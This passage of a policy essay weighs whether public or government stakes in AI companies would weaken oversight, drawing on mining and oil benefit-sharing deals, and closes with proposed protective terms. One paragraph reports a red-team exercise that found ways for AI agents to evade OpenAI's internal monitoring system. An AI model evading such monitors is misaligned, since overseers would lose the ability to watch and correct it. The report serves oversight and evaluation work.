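| What can outsiders enforce? | Very little; no recipient has a claim to the money | The commitments that OpenAI made to the attorneys general | Nothing, unless the parties sign a deal or Congress passes a law | The whole scheme, if Congress passes it and the courts uphold it |

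## What the evidence implies for public stakes in AI companies

Mining and oil deals weakened oversight. Some communities agreed to stay silent, some governments profited from what they regulated, and at Ok Tedi the state gave up its power to pursue BHP. Windfalls may also make citizens less watchful, and voluntary concessions can delay new rules. An AI company's offer could also weaken oversight, but only where it already exists or would otherwise have developed.

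### The oversight AI companies already face

In the United States, states set most of the binding rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows only 72 hours for an incident report. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the fine for a first violation at up to $1 million. That is less than 0.2 percent of any covered developer's annual revenue, because the Act applies only to developers with more than $500 million a year. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits, which no earlier state law did, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

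These laws mostly make companies disclose information. The federal government has no comparable statute, but it has gone further by interrupting or delaying access to models. An executive order of June 2, 2026 asks, but does not require, companies to allow a 30-day government review before a release, according to Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026). That month Anthropic suspended access to its most advanced models because of an order to keep the technology from foreign nationals. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* calls this the first use of US export controls on an AI model. OpenAI then delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly warned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, not to release it without approval.

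Outside evaluators can see further inside the companies, but only when the companies let them. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes three weeks of tests by the evaluation group METR on the system OpenAI uses to watch its AI agents. The testers found several ways for an agent to avoid the system. They also discovered that OpenAI was not monitoring its runs of reinforcement learning, a form of training, when the tests began. OpenAI now monitors those runs for its strongest models. When METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Ekati's watchdog also relied on company data, but a contract entitled it to that data.

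In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed stronger rules, including mandatory risk assessments, evaluators inside the labs, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Congress has not enacted them. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the positions of five large developers and found varied proposals without clear rules.

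The table sets the share offers against each way of losing oversight.

| | Anthropic's fund | Reported 5 percent plan | Sanders bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises of silence | No sign, but grants could bring them | No sign | No sign |
| Government as owner and regulator | Absent | The plan would create it | The bill would create it on a larger scale |
| Immunity for shares | No sign | Possible, because Congress would probably have to act | No sign |
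| Less watchful citizens | Unlikely, because nobody has a definite share | Unlikely at about $14 a year | Possible at $1,000 a year |
| Pre-emption | Possible, mainly of taxes | Possible, mainly of taxes | Does not apply, since the bill is itself a binding rule |

### Promises of silence

Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the reports on the 5 percent plan mention any request that people keep quiet. A company could hardly get 342 million people to sign a non-opposition clause, but it could pay for the silence of the few whose criticism would be best informed.

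OpenAI has already used shares to discourage criticism. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing employees had to promise never to criticize the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the clauses and said it had never taken anyone's vested shares. Like the Pilbara agreements, the contracts bound the people who knew the most, and outsiders learned about them only through leaks. California's whistleblower protections now cover part of this problem.

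Charities also need watching, because Anthropic's fund might make large gifts to them. Anthropic already runs Claude Corps, which pays fellows to work at nonprofits. Fortune (2026) reports that at least 400 host organizations will each receive $10,000 and free credits to use Claude, a total of at least $4 million in cash. A fund paying out $3 billion a year would give away 750 times that amount. Bertrand and colleagues found that a nonprofit that has recently received a company's money is more likely to comment on the same federal rules as the company, in similar words, without any clause requiring it. If a grantee of Anthropic's fund comments on an AI rule, the agency should at least know about the grant.

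### A government that owns what it regulates

The 5 percent plan would create this conflict because it would give the government a vested interest in whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Critics quoted in the original report of the talks, as summarized by The Next Web's *US officials have discussed taking government stakes in AI companies*, said the government would be both shareholder and referee. Anthropic's fund and the OpenAI Foundation don't create this conflict because neither gives the government any shares.

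How serious this is depends on the size of the stake. Suppose a safety review delays new models and takes 2 percent, or $47 billion, off the combined value of Anthropic and OpenAI. If the federal government held 5 percent of the shares, it would lose about $2.4 billion, less than 0.05 percent of the roughly $5.2 trillion it collects in a year. Panguna, by comparison, supplied 17 percent of Papua New Guinea's revenue. The budget alone would therefore give the federal government little reason to regulate the two companies leniently.

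A stake on Sanders's scale would be different. Paying everyone $1,000 a year would equal about 6.5 percent of federal revenue, and voters would notice a cut. Alaska's lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years, and a president facing re-election might likewise be reluctant to approve a safety measure that shrank the payments.

Which officials handle a stake matters even when the stake is small. Altman is understood to have raised the idea with Lutnick, who reportedly also warned him about GPT-5.6 and whose department demanded the government's stake in Intel. At the old Minerals Management Service, royalty staff and rig inspectors worked in different cities, whereas one cabinet secretary could now discuss both the shares and a model's release date with the same executive.

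No report describes an exchange of shares for permission to release a model. The timing also counts against the simplest version of that theory, because Altman first pitched a public stake to Trump in early 2025, more than a year before the dispute over GPT-5.6, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. A host of the podcast transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* lists other possible motives, including winning over the public, befriending Trump and securing government contracts. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked like a "political move" to gain favor.

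AMD and Nvidia have already agreed to give the administration 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China in exchange for export licenses, Tom's Hardware reports. The government therefore earns more when it approves more sales, whatever the security risk. A similar charge on AI models would weaken the reviewers more than a 5 percent shareholding would.

### Immunity in return for shares

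None of the offers limits a company's legal liability. The Sanders bill gives the companies nothing in return for their shares. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to fight OpenAI's restructuring, but they received commitments they can enforce. In July 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general was investigating the company.

Congress would probably have to approve a government stake of this size, and it could add immunity at that point. Papua New Guinea's parliament put BHP's exit and immunity into the same Act and passed it on the day the government introduced it. For AI companies, the most likely equivalent is a federal law that overrides the state laws. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, describes a super PAC, partly funded by OpenAI's president, that is seeking such a law. If one bill created a public fund and also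 cancelled the New York and Illinois laws, residents would gain a few dollars a year and lose the 72-hour incident reports and the audits. Nobody is known to have proposed such a bill. Anyone who wanted to stop one could check bills that set up a fund for provisions on state law.

### Whether shares would make people less watchful

A blog post, *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, argues that the plan would align everyone's interests with the profits of AI companies. The size of the payments makes this doubtful. Five percent of both companies would pay each resident about $14 a year, so a rule that cut the companies' value by a tenth would cost each resident $1.40 a year, too little to make anyone oppose an AI safety law. If each resident received $1,000 a year, the same rule would cost a family of four $400 a year, and its opponents would surely advertise that figure.

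In experiments in Indonesia and Uganda, people demanded more from leaders when they felt that the money was theirs, and a personal share of a definite size encouraged that feeling. An annual payment might therefore make people more curious about how the fund is run, but not necessarily about how the companies test their models. Alaska's dividend debates, for example, are mostly about how to divide the money. Anthropic's fund doesn't define anyone's share, so it probably won't make people more curious about either the fund or the testing.

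### Whether the offers put off new rules

Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies may want a fund as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. Semafor's *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (2026) says the stake could improve relations with the administration and head off a public backlash. According to TechSpot, Altman suggested that the stake could improve relations between the industry and its regulators. Trump told reporters that if Americans benefit from the success of AI, "they're going to like it better" (Fortune, 2026).

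These statements are good evidence that the offers are meant to win acceptance. So far there is little sign that they also hold back safety rules. Illinois enacted its audit law in the same month that newspapers reported OpenAI's talks, and New York has gone ahead with registering developers. The economics of pre-emption also gives little reason to expect that the offers will hold back such rules. A voluntary pollution cut stops a campaign because it supplies part of what the campaigners want. Shares don't make a model safer, so people who want testing have as much to gain from a law as before.

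Shares give people part of what they want if their concern is money, so the rules most at risk are taxes. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser, responded to the plan with "JUST. TAX. THEM." Axios also mentions proposals to tax tokens, the units of text that models process, and Amodei has suggested paying for a universal basic income with taxes on AI firms. Altman's 5 percent is a tenth of what Sanders wants, and Better Than Random's newsletter piece *Wind of change* describes the plan as "Front-running Bernie, basically." If Congress accepted 5 percent and considered the matter settled, the companies would avoid a much larger bill.

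The companies' political spending reveals more about their attitude to safety rules. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, a super PAC that favors lighter regulation, planned to spend $125 million in 2026. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Despite the Bloomberg Law headline, Anthropic (2026) says its donations may not be used to influence any candidate's election. The restriction matters less than it seems, since a group that gets $40 million for public education can spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

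Anthropic's stated aims go well beyond what the state laws require. It wants governments to verify companies' safety claims, impose civil penalties and have a way to block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. These aims are hard to reconcile with the idea that its fund is a bribe to avoid regulation. A cynic can answer that established companies often like rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). But a power to block risky training would apply first to the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. By contrast, in the weeks before the talks about a stake became public, Altman was urging Congress to fund AI testing rather than require approval of models. The suspicion that these offers are meant to pre-empt regulation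 therefore fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, though neither case is proved.

### The arguments over public ownership

None of the companies' arguments for public stakes depends on weakening oversight. Anthropic wants its fund to be able to respond boldly if AI makes life unstable for many workers. Altman argues that a public stake would share the gains widely, and he has written that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules". The OpenAI Foundation said in May that people should have "a stake and a voice" in economic change. But Anthropic's fund currently gives people a stake without a voice, and the reported plan may not give them a voice either.

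The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made that complaint about Anthropic in a social media post that Pollard and Grantham-Philips quote, accusing the company of "Trying to curry public favor while still holding control and resisting disclosure". So far this accurately describes the fund. Anthropic could easily answer the complaint by publishing the rules it has promised and letting outsiders choose some of the recipients.

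Supporters of public ownership want influence over companies as well as a dividend. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, think the real question is whether the public will get a meaningful say in how a handful of companies remake work and public discourse. They criticize the Trump administration for taking stakes in more than two dozen companies with little or no public debate. They also say government shareholdings in firms such as Volkswagen and Renault have limited the export of jobs.

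Volkswagen also shows that public ownership may not uncover misconduct. The German state of Lower Saxony holds a fifth of the votes and two seats on the supervisory board, yet the company cheated on emissions tests for years. American researchers and regulators, who had no ownership stake, exposed the cheating in 2015. A public shareholder can protect local jobs, which are visible and matter to voters, and still not learn what the company's engineers are hiding.

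Another problem with relying on shareholder power is that it is designed for making money. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* notes that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and that the main mechanisms of accountability in corporate law push directors toward stockholders' financial interests. A government might therefore be better off with contracts than with stock. Anthropic's suppliers hold shares without a general vote, but, as Zinner explains, their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. The public could also ask for a contract, with access to test results as its main term.

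Some scholars think legislation can solve the conflict of interest. *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (Avi-Yonah, 2026) summarizes Bearer-Friend and Polcz's argument for a tax paid in shares. They say that because Congress would enact the tax, it would be more transparent and democratically accountable than the Intel deal, and conflict-of-interest rules would apply. LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* similarly contrasts the Intel stake, which it calls ad hoc and opaque, with the funds that legislatures set up in Norway and Singapore. Omarova (2026) distinguishes sovereign wealth funds, development banks and state holding companies, and argues that their success depends heavily on their design. These are good reasons to prefer a statute to a private bargain with the White House. But a statute can contain a conflict too, so Congress also has to get the design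 right. The 1978 offshore law required the government to develop oil and gas quickly, which made it harder to reconcile with the Minerals Management Service's duty to protect workers.

Conservatives object to government ownership on other grounds. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* argues that it would protect incumbents and reduce innovation, and notes that Washington has never taken direct stakes in an industry's most dominant firms. Senator Mike Rounds worries that the government could own part of one company and then find that a better one has come along. Senator Josh Hawley does not want to combine big government with Big Tech, but he is open to the broader idea of a wealth fund (both quoted in *Debatable*). *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (Kimball, 2026) warns that the government would have a reason never to let the companies fail.

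The mining evidence mostly supports these critics on incentives. Papua New Guinea wanted Panguna reopened, and Bougainville's president threatened an exploration license to protect his government's claim to the mine. An owner might also be slow to fund a rival's safer method. The critics disagree with advocates of oversight about what to do instead. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), treats ownership as another version of the political control that people demand whenever a powerful technology appears. But someone could accept the case against ownership and still want independent inspectors.

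### What the polls measure

Most Americans seem to like the idea of public ownership. In a Verasight poll of 1,690 US adults, 69 percent supported forcing AI companies to transfer 50 percent of their stock to a public sovereign wealth fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). That support is striking because "forcing" has negative connotations. Another poll, which The Next Web cites, found that 55 percent of Americans expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

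Stanciuc lists wording effects among the reasons for caution. The proposition also combines money and control. The 69 percent may include people who want $1,000 a year, people who want the public to have a vote on dangerous products, and people who want to punish the companies. A more useful poll would separate these motives, for example by asking whether people would prefer $200 each or an independent inspector who could halt a release. That is essentially the choice between the two copper towns. Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, makes the same distinction for policy by asking which forms of ownership spread the gains of AI and which strengthen oversight.

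### Where the comparison with mining breaks down

People who live near a mine have some power over it because they can block the road and cost the company millions of dollars a week. Apart from its data centers, an AI company has no single site where the people it affects could gather to stop it. Users can leave, but workers whose employers buy the software cannot. No community can vote on the release of a model the way village councils in Orissa voted down a bauxite mine.

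The federal government is the closest counterpart to the villagers at the roadblock, because it has already delayed AI releases. A federal stake is therefore riskier than one would expect from the small sums involved. At Ok Tedi, villagers could still go to an Australian court that had no financial stake in the mine. If a stake made the federal government's judgment less independent, there might be nobody else who could stop a release in time.

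Harm from AI can also reach people far outside any deal. In the mining cases, benefit-sharing deals left out the villages downstream. Similarly, a dividend to US residents would leave out the roughly 96 percent of the world's population that lives elsewhere. Better Than Random argues that the wealth from AI belongs to people everywhere, because AI companies trained their models on humanity's collective knowledge. Foreigners may also trust American AI less if the US government owns part of it. *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (2026) predicts that distrust of governments will strengthen the push for homegrown alternatives.

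Some of the harm AI could cause may be irreversible. Waste in the Ok Tedi river could take 50 years or more to clear, but engineers know what a recovered river looks like. Nobody can promise a similar recovery if a model helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developers' control. Payments after such harm would be of little use, so powers to object to dangerous work and stop it in advance matter even more than they do at a mine.

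Shares are also poor insurance against an accident. If Anthropic's fund held $75 billion in Anthropic shares and a disaster cut their price by 80 percent, the fund would have $15 billion left just when victims needed compensation. By contrast, the security deposit at the Ekati mine kept its value when the mine's owner failed. Shares are much better insurance against job losses, because AI companies will probably be worth most if AI replaces many workers.

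Finally, the right to information is harder to replace in AI than in mining, where outsiders can test a river themselves. The citizens' council in Alaska has tested mussels for oil since 1993 without needing Alyeska's permission. An outside evaluator can test a released AI model, but needs the company's cooperation to learn how it trains and monitors its most advanced systems.

### Terms that would protect oversight

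The mining cases suggest that the contract for a public stake should say that no one, including charities and workers, loses the right to speak, sue or campaign by accepting money. Ekati's agreement included a similar protection for Aboriginal and treaty rights. Under Nigeria's law, payments can shrink if unrest damages oil facilities. Payments from a public stake should not shrink when people protest, and no one should lose shares for criticizing a company.

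The body that holds the shares should be separate from the one that reviews models, and the two should not answer to the same cabinet secretary. The second condition is hard to meet. In Norway, for example, the safety agency still answers to the energy minister. It would also help to give the chief reviewer a fixed term, as the Deepwater Horizon commission recommended for the head of offshore safety.

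Gradually selling the fund's AI shares and buying others would also help. Norway's oil fund holds shares in thousands of companies around the world, and Alaska's dividend hardly depends on any one oil field, so neither gives citizens much reason to protect a particular company. But a diversified fund would miss some of the gains if AI companies came to dominate the economy, and it would give up the votes that Sanders wants. The Sanders bill forbids sales, so the fund would keep both the votes and the conflict of interest.

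A stake should come with no release from past or future liability. Ok Tedi shows that such a release may be worth far more than it seems at signing, and that a fund can even end up owing the company an indemnity. Companies should also post security in cash or guarantees, as Ekati's owners did, because a company's shares fall in value when the company causes harm.

Part of the money should pay for independent evaluators. If Anthropic's fund sold 1 percent of its shares and put the $750 million in a separate trust, the trust could spend $30 million a year at a 4 percent payout. The company should not choose the trustees. Diavik's board lost its secure funding as the mine closed, so the trust should last as long as dangerous models remain in use. The evaluators would need a contractual right to see internal test results and publish their findings. Anthropic decided on its own redactions, which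 may have been justified, but a neutral arbitrator should decide what is too dangerous to publish.

A fund's beneficiaries need a way to enforce its rules. The communities along the Ok Tedi and Fly rivers lost in court because the Ok Tedi fund owed them no fiduciary duty, and the fund's members could rewrite the rules on appointing directors because nobody had protected those rules. A fund for displaced workers should name them as beneficiaries, give them seats on the board and let them sue. These rules should be in place before the shares become so valuable that nobody wants to share control. Anthropic can still do this, since its board has not yet approved a structure for its fund.

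A company could go further and agree in a contract to suspend a release if the evaluators found a serious danger, as a few Australian mining companies agreed to suspend operations. But a rival without such a contract could release a similar model the next week, so the power to stop a release has to come from a law that binds all the companies. In Alaska, the citizens' council already had a contract when Congress made one compulsory.
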